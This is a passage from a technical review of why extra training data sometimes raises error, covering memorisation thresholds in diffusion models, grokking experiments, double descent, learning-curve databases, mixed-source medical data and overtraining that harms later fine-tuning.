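| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4,000 | just under 21,400 | 32,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4,000 | 7,700 | 16,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 2,000 | 5,900 | 16,000 |
| LSUN-Church (photographs of churches) | 2,000 | 4,900 | 16,000 |

The digit and clothing models had the same design and 24.5 million parameters each, and both were trained on 28 × 28 greyscale images. Yet blends peaked at a training set almost three times as large for digits as for clothing, perhaps because a digit takes fewer bits to store. We can't work out the size of the network from the number of images at the peak unless we also know how much information each image contains.

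Larger networks kept copying with larger training sets, but the increase was not proportional to network size. Quadrupling the number of parameters moved the peak for CIFAR-10 from about 2,600 images to 5,900, and the peak for churches only from 4,900 to 6,100.

Other measurements support the comparison with false memories. Pham added noise to generated images and measured how much the model could remove and still return to the same image. Copies survived the most noise, blends somewhat less and new images almost none. This suggests that the model holds blends as stable states, much as it holds copies. The blends may combine local features from several training images, and Pham doesn't claim that they are simple mixtures.

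The number of blends is less certain. They made up only about 4% of the generated images at the CIFAR-10 peak, and 6% when Pham generated twice as many images, which gave more chances to find a duplicate. Pham also set the cut-offs for near-duplicates by hand for each training-set size. The evidence from a large model, Stable Diffusion, comes from a few hand-picked examples.

Pham found a similar change in text diffusion models with 24 million to 384 million parameters. These models start from random words and replace them step by step. Pham replaced some of the words in a sentence and measured how many words the model got right when restoring the original. With little training data, the models restored their training sentences perfectly but made mistakes in unseen ones. With more data, they got worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until the two accuracy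 rates were equal. The largest model needed much more data to reach that point.

### A full memory or unfinished training?

A model may also fail to copy its training images because training stopped too soon. Marion and Wu trained diffusion models on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10 and took copying to begin when the error on unseen images started to diverge from the training error. The number of training steps before copying began was proportional to the number of training images. Marion and Wu note that Bonnaire et al. and Favero et al. had independently found the same relation in 2025.

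The researchers conclude that ordinary networks have the capacity to memorise their training data, and that large image generators mostly avoid copying because nobody trains them for long enough. They also doubt that the ratio of capacity to data can explain the results. More data and a larger model both improved the images, but more data delayed copying, while a larger model started copying sooner.

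Common measures of image quality would not detect the change. They compare the generated images as a group with a set of real ones. Marion and Wu got almost the same scores whether or not the real images came from the training set, even after the model had begun to copy.

Training time could also explain some of Pham's results. Pham trained the CIFAR-10 models for 500,000 steps with 128 images per step, or 64 million images counting repeats. With 5,900 training images, each one appeared about 10,900 times, but with the full 50,000, each appeared only 1,280 times, which gave the model much less opportunity to memorise it. The effect of model size can't separate the two explanations, because a larger network both has more room and starts copying sooner. Training the same models for twice as long would be a clearer test. The peak in blends should move to roughly twice as many images if time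 is the limit, and stay at about 5,900 if storage is.

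## Experiments that vary one cause: what sets the breaking point

Researchers have changed one condition in smaller networks and checked whether the breaking point moved, to separate limits on storage from limits on training time. The breaking point here is mostly the training-set size at which a network switches from memorising the training data to generalising. Error on new data may change at the same size, but a failure to fit the training set is a separate event.

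### Four explanations and their predictions

Morris and colleagues suggest that a network generalises because it has no room left to memorise more examples. Varma and colleagues think it still has room, but that memorising eventually needs larger weights than generalising. Another possible explanation is that a small training set contains too little evidence of the pattern, however much room the network has. Or the network may learn one solution sooner, which removes the errors it would have needed to learn the other.

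| Explanation | What should move the breaking point | What should leave it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage runs out | Number of parameters | Further training, once the network has settled |
| Memorising costs too much | Relative cost of the two solutions | Strength of weight decay, if both solutions fit the data |
| The data at last show the pattern | How often each feature appears | Number of parameters |
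| One solution is learned faster | Learning speeds and training time | Spare storage, unless it changes the speeds |

More than one of these can be true. In a simulation by Varma and colleagues, a network grokked only if the generalising solution was more efficient than the memorising one and slower to learn. If it was less efficient, the network went on memorising. If the network learned both solutions equally fast, it generalised without a delay.

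### About ten appearances per feature

In 2023 Adam Jermyn asked what determines when the toy superposition network starts to represent features, and Henighan and colleagues offered two possibilities. The network may no longer be able to keep its examples in superposition, for instance because weight decay limits its weights. Stronger weight decay should then make it switch to features with fewer training examples. Alternatively, each feature may have to appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can tell it apart from the rest.

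Changing the weight decay did not move the switch, which is evidence against weight size as the cause in the toy network. This network can't fit a large training set exactly, so it has to trade error against the size of its weights, and weight decay determines the balance. If both solutions fit the training set, the same result wouldn't rule out weight size, since Varma and colleagues predict it in that case too.

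Jermyn then varied how rare the features were. If a feature is active in a fraction q of examples, it appears about qT times in T examples. Networks trained with very different values of q all started to represent features once each feature had appeared roughly 10 times. That takes about 10,000 examples if features are active 0.1% of the time, and about 1,000 if they are active 1% of the time. The switch came at 5,000 examples (5 appearances) in the original experiment and 20,000 (20 appearances) in Jermyn's replication, so the figure of 10 is only accurate to within a factor of two.

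Making features more common also puts more information into each example. With 10,000 features in both cases, recording which ones are active takes about 114 bits when q is 0.1% and about 808 bits when q is 1%. A memory of fixed size would therefore hold about one-seventh as many examples at the higher q. That is close to the tenfold change expected if the breaking point depends on how many times each feature has appeared, so this test can't easily separate that explanation from a limit on storage.

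Morris and colleagues found that transformers can memorize 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the network's 30,000 parameters could record the active features of only about 950 examples. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from transformers, but it suggests that the network fills its memory well before it represents any features, and that a full memory isn't enough to produce them.

Adding hidden dimensions should be a cleaner test because it increases storage without changing how often features appear, but the curves for different values of q lined up less well in networks with more hidden dimensions. Jermyn also could not explain why the strongest features took up less of the hidden layer as the dataset grew beyond the switch. He called the result suggestive and thought there might be more going on.

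### Networks with room to spare

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye tested the storage explanation more directly. They trained small transformers on half of the table for division modulo a prime number p, varying p and the width of the network. Nearly all the networks eventually generalised. Song and Ye wanted to predict whether a network would memorise first, and so grok, or generalise straight away.

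Song and Ye first measured capacity with random answers and found 0.785 bits per parameter. This is much lower than Morris and colleagues' figure, perhaps because Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Grokking began at a larger network size than the one where capacity roughly matches the training set, so the networks did not memorise whenever they had room. With p = 107, the training answers contain about 38,000 bits. A network with 137,000 parameters can store nearly three times as much, yet at least one of its ten runs generalised with no delay. With 145,000 parameters, all ten runs memorised first, though one of them generalised just one epoch later.

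Song and Ye explain this by comparing learning speeds. They timed how long networks took to memorise random answers with the same information content as the training set. Let f be the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. The average time, in epochs, was close to

T = 12.068 × exp(11.109 f)

for f between about 0.02 and 0.51. Filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs, filling a quarter takes 194, and filling half takes 3,100. Memorising therefore becomes very slow long before the network is full.

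The formula probably understates how slow training becomes, because Song and Ye averaged only the runs that finished within 5,000 epochs. When they allowed more time, two networks with f = 0.49 needed more than 10,000 epochs. Networks with f = 0.56 and f = 0.60 still hadn't memorised the answers after 30,000. If such a network fails to fit its training set, we can't conclude that it has run out of storage.

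The time to generalise is roughly proportional to P^(−1.11), where P is the number of parameters, so doubling the network cuts that time by slightly more than half. Doubling the network also halves f. If f falls from 0.4 to 0.2, memorising becomes about nine times faster, so a larger network can start to grok by memorising the data before it generalises.

Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which the two times crossed ranked the primes in almost the same order as the observed size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988). It also predicted that observed size better than capacity alone did. But grokking consistently began in smaller networks than predicted, typically by about 32%. This gap changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each new setting.

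The comparison has two other weaknesses. Song and Ye measured both the time to generalise and the delay from the same training runs, so the prediction wasn't fully independent of the result. They also measured training accuracy with dropout switched on. In the random-answer experiments, measuring without dropout made memorising look two to fourteen times faster. Some of the networks that seemed to generalise immediately may therefore have memorised their training sets first.

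### A predicted limit near 168

Once f is small, making the network larger hardly speeds up memorising. Reducing f from 0.04 to 0.02 cuts the time to memorise by only about a fifth, but still halves the time to generalise. A larger prime means more data, so the network must be larger before f becomes small, and by then it generalises very quickly. Above some prime, memorising should therefore never be faster than generalising, whatever the network's size.

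Song and Ye calculated this limit as 167.89, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193, and then tested larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried had a delay in all ten runs, as predicted. Just above the limit, however, three network sizes at 173, one at 181 and one at 191 did have a delay in all ten runs.

The agreement at 197 and 199 depends partly on the strict criterion. At 197, one network size had a delay of one or two epochs in eight of its ten runs, but it didn't count because the other two runs had no delay. Song and Ye also measured the two learning times directly at 197 and found that they crossed at about 12 million parameters, although the fitted formulas predicted no crossing.

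The trend is better supported than the predicted limit of 168, which depends on the runs used to fit the memorising formula. Song and Ye calculated 168 with a version fitted to a narrower selection of runs, 2.94 × exp(15.5 f). The full-range formula gives a limit of about 117 in the same calculation, and they saw consistent grokking at 127 and 139. At the predicted limit, f is about 0.07, well outside the range of the narrower fit.

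Song and Ye ran a more convincing test, changing the amount of data while keeping the task the same. If the speed explanation is right, grokking should return at 197 when the training set is small enough to memorise quickly. They cut the training share from 50% of the table to 40%, 30% and 25%, and grokking returned each time, starting at about 760,000, 214,000 and 107,000 parameters respectively.

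### Changing the speed directly

Changing a network's size affects both its storage and its speed. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found a way to change only the speed. They gave a small transformer prompts of 100 items from a fixed set, each labelled +1 or −1, followed by one of those items again without its label. The network could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

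The network memorised the labels when the set had far fewer than 10,000 items and learned to copy when it had far more. When Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorising part separately, it could learn at least 50,000 labels, so a lack of capacity could not explain the switch. The penalty on large weights was also an unlikely explanation, because the weight decay was only 10⁻¹⁰.

By their theory, the time needed to learn copying is proportional to the prompt length N. The time needed to memorise K labels grew in their measurements as about K^0.7. The switch should come where the two times match:

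K^0.7 ∝ N, so K ∝ N^1.43

Doubling the prompt length should therefore multiply the breaking point by about 2.7. The storage explanation predicts no change, because longer prompts add no labels to the set. In the experiments the exponent was 1.41, which also gives a factor of about 2.7 per doubling. Nguyen and Reddy say that storage could still matter in other networks.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) later found both limits in the same network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A Markov chain gives the probability of each next state from the current one. A network can predict the next state by memorising the chains, recognising which one produced the sequence and recalling its probabilities, or by using what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. The second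 method also works for new chains.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised and never learned to generalise, but with more, they learned to generalise first. To test whether learning speed set this threshold, Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in one part of the generalising circuit and changed nothing else about the training. The threshold roughly doubled, even though the network's design and storage were the same. This is some of the clearest evidence that learning speed can set a breaking point.

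They also sped up memorising by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence, and this raised the threshold about tenfold. That result is harder to interpret because the extra information makes memorising easier as well as faster.

A network that generalises with slightly more than 94 chains switches to memorising if it is trained for long enough. Gibson and colleagues found that the wait before this switch is roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. The wait with 6,000 chains is about 36 times as long as with 1,000. Above about 7,000 chains, they expect the network never to memorise, and they link this limit to how many chains it can represent. No finite training run can confirm that a network will never memorise, but a separate count of how many chains the networks had memorised gave a similar figure.

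### Weight decay and a limit on training steps

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied several conditions in one large experiment. It used networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. There were 384 combinations of task, width, training share, learning rate and weight decay, with one run each and a limit of 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that finished without numerical failure, 297 generalised. In those runs, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to

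width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × (learning rate)^(−0.50) × (weight decay)^(−0.64)

Doubling the data lets a network generalise in about a quarter of the time, while doubling its width cuts the time by only 17%. Kataria concludes that the amount of data and the strength of regularisation matter much more than the network's capacity. These results are about the time to generalise, so they don't directly show the dataset size at which a network switches.

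The effect of network size also differs a lot between studies. Kataria's experiment quadrupled the width of the networks, which raised the number of parameters from about 100,000 to 960,000. Based on that comparison, doubling the parameters would shorten the time by only about 11%. In the transformers that Song and Ye trained, doubling the parameters shortened the time by more than half. The two studies used different networks and measured time differently, but the gap suggests that neither exponent holds in general.

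Kataria also reports a sharp boundary in weight decay. Nearly every network generalised when it was 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60% did when it was 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below about 1.0 the memorising solution is stable, so more training wouldn't help. This seems to contradict Varma and colleagues, who found that changing the weight decay didn't change the critical dataset size.

The limit on training steps can explain the difference. Cutting the weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes a network take 4.4 times as long to generalise, according to Kataria's formula. A network that needs 50,000 steps at 1.0 would need about 218,000 at 0.1, which is past the limit, so it would count as a failure. Varma and colleagues had allowed for such an effect on the time to grok.

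We can also work out how a step limit would affect the apparent breaking point. If the time to generalise has to stay below a fixed limit, the smallest training set that succeeds is proportional to

(weight decay)^(−0.64/2.04) ≈ (weight decay)^(−0.31)

Raising the weight decay tenfold would therefore halve the apparent breaking point, even if the solution that training would eventually reach stayed the same. The ungrokking experiments mostly avoided this problem because their networks had already generalised.

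Kataria's smallest training set for addition modulo 113 had about 3,800 examples, well above the critical size of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 that Varma and colleagues found. If the critical size is similar in Kataria's networks, all the addition runs should generalise eventually.

The results at weak weight decay also fit this reading. Even if all 59 failures and all 28 runs with numerical failures had a weight decay below 1.0, 64% of the completed runs below 1.0 would still have generalised. For one combination with a weight decay of 0.1, Kataria repeated the training five times, and all five networks generalised, after about 13,000 steps on average. Kataria also notes in the appendix that, near the boundary, chance can decide whether a network generalises within the limit.

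I think the boundary at 1.0 mostly marks where the step limit starts to matter. Some of the failed networks might never have generalised, and only longer training could show whether that is true.

### Why one threshold isn't enough

The formula from Song and Ye shows how a breaking point set by learning speed could be mistaken for one set by storage. Suppose that generalising took 200 epochs in networks of every size. Memorising would take longer than that once the data filled about a quarter of the network's capacity. If we doubled the number of parameters, a quarter of the capacity would hold twice as much data, so the breaking point would double. The storage explanation predicts the same doubling, even though three quarters of the capacity would be unused at the breaking point.

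Diffusion models have the same ambiguity. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) found that a network of width W trained on n examples began memorising after a time proportional to n/W, while the time to generalise did not depend on n. If training stops after t steps, the largest training set that a network starts to memorise is therefore proportional to Wt. Wider networks memorise larger training sets, as they would if storage were the limit.

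In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), even networks with far more parameters than they needed generalised before they began to memorise. This result does not rule out a storage limit with larger training sets, where memorising might never begin.

In the networks that Gibson and colleagues trained, someone who took the threshold of 94 chains as a measure of storage would underestimate the number of chains the network can memorise by a factor of about 70. This error can't be detected from the threshold alone. The evidence for it comes from slowing down one circuit and from training for longer.

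A useful test therefore has to change one possible cause without changing the others, and many obvious choices change several at once. Adding parameters changes how much the model can store and both learning speeds. Making features rarer changes the evidence for the pattern and the information in each example. Adding data changes almost all the possible causes. Slowing down a single circuit is better, but the experimenter has to know which part of the network to slow down.

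We can learn from a clean test what limits each solution, but not how it works. Gibson and colleagues identified the generalising circuit by removing connections one at a time and measuring how the network's predictions changed. They also showed that, in some network designs, the type of circuit that memorises chains can generalise to new chains as well as the usual generalising circuit does.

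## Surveys and large models: how often more data hurts

Researchers chose most of the tasks described so far because they expected the model to break. To learn how often error rises with more data on ordinary problems, we need learning curves for many datasets chosen without regard to their curves.

### Two databases of learning curves

The first large collection, LCDB 1.0, appeared in 2022. It listed 246 datasets and 20 learners, meaning programs that train a classifier, although Yan and colleagues counted usable curves for only 196 datasets. Its makers concluded that most curves fall steadily, with diminishing returns and no peak. Felix Mohr and Tom Viering, who had worked on LCDB 1.0, then helped build LCDB 1.1, which led to a different conclusion.

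LCDB 1.1 has four times as many training-set sizes. Each size is about 9% larger than the one before, compared with 41% in LCDB 1.0, so a narrow peak is harder to miss. The statistical test is also new. The earlier analysis compared only neighbouring sizes, which can miss a slow rise made of many small steps. Yan and colleagues instead did the following for each curve:

1. Train the learner 25 times at each size, on different splits of the data, and average the error rates.
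2. Compare every pair of sizes and find the largest rise in error from a smaller size to a larger one.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the rise is too large to put down to variation between the splits.
4. Divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of pairs, because the largest of many differences is often large by chance.

A curve that runs from 16 to about 1,100 examples has 50 sizes and 1,225 pairs of sizes, so a rise counts only if its p-value is below 0.00004, which is a strict threshold. But the 25 splits share many examples and the t-test treats them as independent, so its p-values may be too small.

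| Share of curves | LCDB 1.0 | LCDB 1.1, unscaled | LCDB 1.1, standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rises significantly | 5.1% | 11.1% | 9.2% |
| Peak | 2.5% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Dip | 4.6% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Any bad behaviour | 8.1% | 14.3% | 11.2% |

In LCDB 1.1, more data significantly hurt performance in about one learning curve in nine. The broader "any bad behaviour" category also includes curves that improve too suddenly. These figures come from 72 carefully chosen datasets, and the full set of 265 gives almost the same results.

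Although LCDB 1.0 contained only unscaled data, scaling doesn't explain its disagreement with LCDB 1.1, because the 8.1% and 14.3% figures both come from unscaled curves. Many learners are sensitive to the units of their inputs, but standardising every input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 removes only about a fifth of the bad curves in LCDB 1.1. The choice of datasets probably isn't the reason either, since the full version of LCDB 1.1 includes all the LCDB 1.0 datasets. The remaining possible explanations are the finer spacing of training-set sizes, the added learners and the smaller number of missing curves.

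The overall share depends heavily on which learners are in the database. Seven of the 23 produce about 80% of the bad curves. One of these seven is quadratic discriminant analysis, which Yan and colleagues say they excluded because they couldn't reproduce its results exactly. But their figures for individual learners average 14.3% only if it is included, and 12.6% if it is not.

| Learner (unscaled data) | Any bad behaviour | Peak | Dip |
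| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 65.3% | 2.8% | 56.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.6% | 37.5% | 1.4% |
| Small neural network | 29.2% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Ridge classifier | 20.8% | 13.9% | 4.2% |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More training data is therefore unlikely to hurt gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, but it is likely to hurt linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary based on the average of each class and the way the inputs vary together.

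### The same peak from two causes

The peaks for linear discriminant analysis occur where the number of examples roughly equals the number of inputs, as the theory for linear regression would suggest. Yan and colleagues probably missed some of these peaks, because about 15% of the 72 datasets have fewer than 16 inputs and the smallest training set had 16 examples.

The neural network's error peaks at a few specific training-set sizes because of how the program divides the data into batches. It trains on small batches of examples, and the last batch contains whatever is left over. With batches of 200, for instance, a training set of 401 examples ends with a batch of one. Such a tiny batch disturbs training and raises the error. Standardising the inputs removed these peaks.

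Both learners have a breaking point at which error on new data rises. Its location shows the number of inputs for one learner and the remainder from a division for the other. A survey can count both kinds of peak, but the curves alone don't show which kind each peak is.

The effect of scaling on the ridge classifier also fits the theory. Rescaling every input to the range from 0 to 1 cut the share of peaks from 13.9% to 1.4%, while standardising the inputs only reduced it to 12.5%. This is probably because the penalty had a fixed size, so it had more effect when the inputs were smaller.

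The figures for dips need more caution. In a database, "dip" can only mean that error hadn't recovered by the largest available training size, so more data might turn some dips into peaks. The test for dips also makes fewer comparisons than the test for rises, so it is less strict. On standardised data, the sigmoid support vector machine dips on 54% of datasets, but its error rises significantly on only 44%. Every true dip includes a rise, so at least one of these figures must be inaccurate.

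Bad curves cause practical problems even when the rise is small. Formulas for predicting a curve from its early part fitted rising curves with a typical squared error more than ten times as large as for other curves. Another time-saving method tests many learners on a small sample, drops the worst and repeats with more data. It found the best learner less often when the learners' curves crossed.

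Yan and colleagues used the default settings of every learner and haven't tested whether tuning would remove the bad behaviour. They say its causes are unclear.

### Deep double descent

These databases cover fairly small tables of data. The best-known evidence for larger networks is *Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 OpenAI study led by Preetum Nakkiran, which people still cite as a reason to expect harm from more data. It found that image classifiers and translation models had the highest error on new data when they were barely able to fit their training sets.

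Nobody can read the interpolation threshold of a neural network off its parameter count, so Nakkiran's team defined a quantity they could measure. The effective model complexity of a training procedure is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly, on average:

EMC = max { n : E[training error on n examples] ≤ ε }

Here ε is a small tolerance. The definition covers the whole training procedure, so training for longer can raise the effective complexity without adding parameters. The researchers hypothesized that raising the effective complexity reduces error on new data when it is far below or far above n, but may increase error when it is close to n. They didn't specify how close it has to be.

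Effective complexity depends jointly on the model, the training procedure and the data, as least-squares regression shows. The average training error in that case is σ²(1 − d/n), which stays within ε until n reaches d/(1 − ε/σ²). With 1,000 weights and a tolerance of a tenth of the noise variance, the effective complexity is 1,111. Without noise, it is infinite. Effective complexity is also a breaking point, the training-set size at which exact fitting fails. The hypothesis connects that failure to a rise in error, but does not explain how the network stores what it has learned.

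The clearest case of more data hurting involved transformers that translated between languages. A larger training set lowered error for most model sizes, but it also moved the peak in error towards larger models, because fitting more examples takes a larger model. Some medium-sized models were past the peak with the small training set but close to it with the large one, so they translated worse when trained on 4.5 times as much data.

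The researchers had added no errors to the translation data. In other experiments they deliberately mislabeled some images, which made the peak much more visible. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows an example with 15% of the labels wrong. OpenAI offered an intuition for this: a model at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit its training set, and forcing it to fit wrong labels as well ruins the rest of what it has learned. A larger model has many ways to fit the same data, and training tends to find a good one.

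Early stopping ends training when error on held-out data stops improving. This usually happens before a network has fitted the wrong labels, so the network never reaches the point where the damage is greatest. The peaks in the 2019 study appeared in networks trained without early stopping or regularisation.

### Why large language models rarely show the peak

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. It suggests that ordinary training practices, including early stopping, may be the reason.

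The amount of data is another likely reason. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with one billion parameters can store about 3.6 billion bits. If it trains on 3 trillion tokens, that is roughly 0.001 bits per token. This is far too little to memorise the training set, so the model is well past the peak near capacity. Most of the text also appears only once or a few times in training, so the model has little chance to fit any passage exactly.

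*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that models overfit when developers run out of new text and make many passes over the same data, and that heavy regularisation helps. The overfitting showed up in scores on standard tests only after twice as many passes as it took to show up in the loss on held-out text. This harm comes from reusing examples, so adding new ones should reduce it.

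### Merging data from different sources

A learning curve assumes that every example comes from the same source. Novikov makes constant conditions part of the definition of repeated learning, because otherwise we can't tell whether the learner or its surroundings caused a change in the result. In practice, people often get more data by adding a second source.

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Signs in the lungs correctly identify 80% of the sick patients and 80% of the healthy ones. A model trained on these images learns to use the signs and is equally accurate, and we'll assume it works as well at hospital B.

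Suppose we now add 1,000 X-rays from hospital B, where 900 of the patients have pneumonia and the images have a distinctive mark in one corner. For an image with this mark, the odds of pneumonia are 9 to 1 before considering the lungs. Healthy-looking lungs are four times as common among healthy patients as among sick ones, so they only reduce the odds to 9 to 4. The most accurate rule is therefore to call every patient at B sick.

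| Correct answers | Trained on A | Trained on A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All patients at A | 80% | 80% |
| Sick patients at B | 80% | 100% |
| Healthy patients at B | 80% | 0% |
| Both hospitals together | 80% | 85% |

After training on twice as much data, the model has learned a spurious link between the mark and the disease. Average accuracy still goes up, so a test on random images from the merged data would make the second hospital's data look helpful. The harm is visible only if we test the groups separately. It would be obvious at a third hospital that used the same mark but had mostly healthy patients.

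Compton, Zhang and colleagues found this effect in real chest X-rays in *When More Is Less* (2023), which tested combinations of four datasets and nine diagnoses. In 43% of cases, adding a second hospital's training data lowered the model's accuracy for its worst-served group. Balancing the data so that the disease was equally common at each hospital helped only in some cases. In the invented example, balancing B would mean throwing away 800 of its 1,000 images.

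The training data can also shift without anyone adding a new source. In active learning, the learning algorithm selects which examples people label next, so its training set gradually stops resembling the data it will be used on. Loog and Viering note that published learning curves for active learning regularly show dips in performance.

### Longer pre-training can spoil fine-tuning

Developers usually pre-train a language model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset, for example to follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pre-training data can make a model better before fine-tuning but worse after it. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

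Their main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They took copies saved at different points during pre-training and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on science questions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it did about as well as a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion. Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more tokens had always done better.

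Springer and colleagues think that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained on more tokens. As the number of tokens grew, the error of the noisy models fell and then rose, because the damage eventually outweighed the benefit of extra training. With more noise, the rise began at fewer tokens. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, with larger training steps acting like stronger noise.

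They also worked out a simple case in which this has to happen. A network made of two d × d weight matrices, with no nonlinear step, learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength s removes s² from the error. But the network now has weights that carry this pattern, and noise of variance γ² in every weight disturbs them, which adds 2dγ²s. Learning the pattern therefore makes the noisy network worse if

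s < 2dγ²

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 removes 4 from the error and adds back 1. Learning a pattern of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the error increases overall. Halving the standard deviation of the noise lowers the cutoff to 0.125, and the weaker pattern becomes worth learning. The breaking point, where error after the disturbance starts to rise, therefore depends on the size of the disturbance as well as on the network.

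Springer and colleagues didn't see the effect in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens. This isn't very reassuring, because that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B began to get worse at around 2,500.

### More data or smaller steps?

The later saved copies of OLMo-1B had trained on more data. They had also trained with smaller steps, because developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, as pre-training goes on.

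In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that lowering the learning rate during pre-training matters more than the number of tokens alone. They studied SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only near the end. Both models' sensitivity to random changes in their weights stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

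In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters without lowering the learning rate after the initial warm-up. These models performed worse than models trained with the usual learning rate decay before fine-tuning, but better afterwards. The larger one then beat the best conventional model by 1.1 points on average, and the smaller one by 0.3.

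The learning rate may not be the whole explanation. When Springer and colleagues trained small models, the rate always ended at zero, yet sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of how training ends.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, include three of the people behind the original study. They approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

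½ × (distance the weights move)² × (how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction)

Watts and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model for 50 billion tokens with a method that steers the weights toward flatter regions of the loss. After fine-tuning on mathematics, this model lost 31% less of its general ability than a model with the usual training. The method did not help when the fine-tuning data was music. The experiment supports sensitivity as a cause, since reducing it usually reduced the harm.

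An independent group, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), reproduced the original decline in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B copies from different stages of pre-training, and later copies did worse. They then changed only the fine-tuning, either moving gradually from the pre-training text to the new data or continuing to mix in some of the old text. With these methods, later copies did at least as well as earlier ones. On one of the two instruction datasets, the final copy gave the best result of all.

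That experiment is also strong evidence against treating this breaking point as a fact about a model's internal structure. It used the same pre-trained weights each time, and whether the extra data appeared to hurt depended on what was done to those weights afterward.

These are small models by the standards of 2026, and the losses were a few percentage points. A sensible way to choose how long to pre-train is to fine-tune copies saved at different points and compare the results, because scores before fine-tuning can rank the copies in the wrong order.

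### Finding the cause in practice

When error goes up after someone adds data, the first step is to repeat the training on several random subsets of each size, because a rise in a single run may be bad luck. It also helps to record the training error, the loss used in training as measured on held-out data, and the error for each source separately.

| Check | Peak near the interpolation threshold | Dip | Bad data source |
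| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training error where the rise begins | Zero or close to it | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern |
| Tuned penalty or early stopping | Usually removes the rise | Often doesn't help | Often doesn't help |
| Training loss on held-out data | Usually rises too | Can keep falling | Can keep falling on the merged data |
| Same number of examples, different mix of sources | Little change if the sources are alike | Little change if the sources are alike | Error changes for some groups |

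The third check is especially useful for dips. In the earlier example with three clusters, the average squared loss on new data falls from more than 2,000 with five examples to 0.88 with unlimited data, even though the error rate rises. When this happens, a different loss or a richer model is a better remedy than a stronger penalty.

To test a suspected bad source, we should keep the number of examples fixed while changing the mix. For example, we could compare a model trained on 1,000 images from hospital A with one trained on 500 images each from hospitals A and B. If the model trained on the mixture does worse on healthy patients at B, the amount of data can't be the reason. Another warning sign is that a simple classifier can tell which hospital an image came from and the disease is much more common at one hospital than at the other.

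Error rises with more data in both a peak and a dip, but it later recovers only in a peak. If there is no more data to collect, tuning the penalty is the quickest way to tell them apart, although it isn't conclusive. Changing the batch size is also worth trying, because if the peak moves with it, the cause is probably the training program, as it was for the small neural networks in LCDB 1.1.
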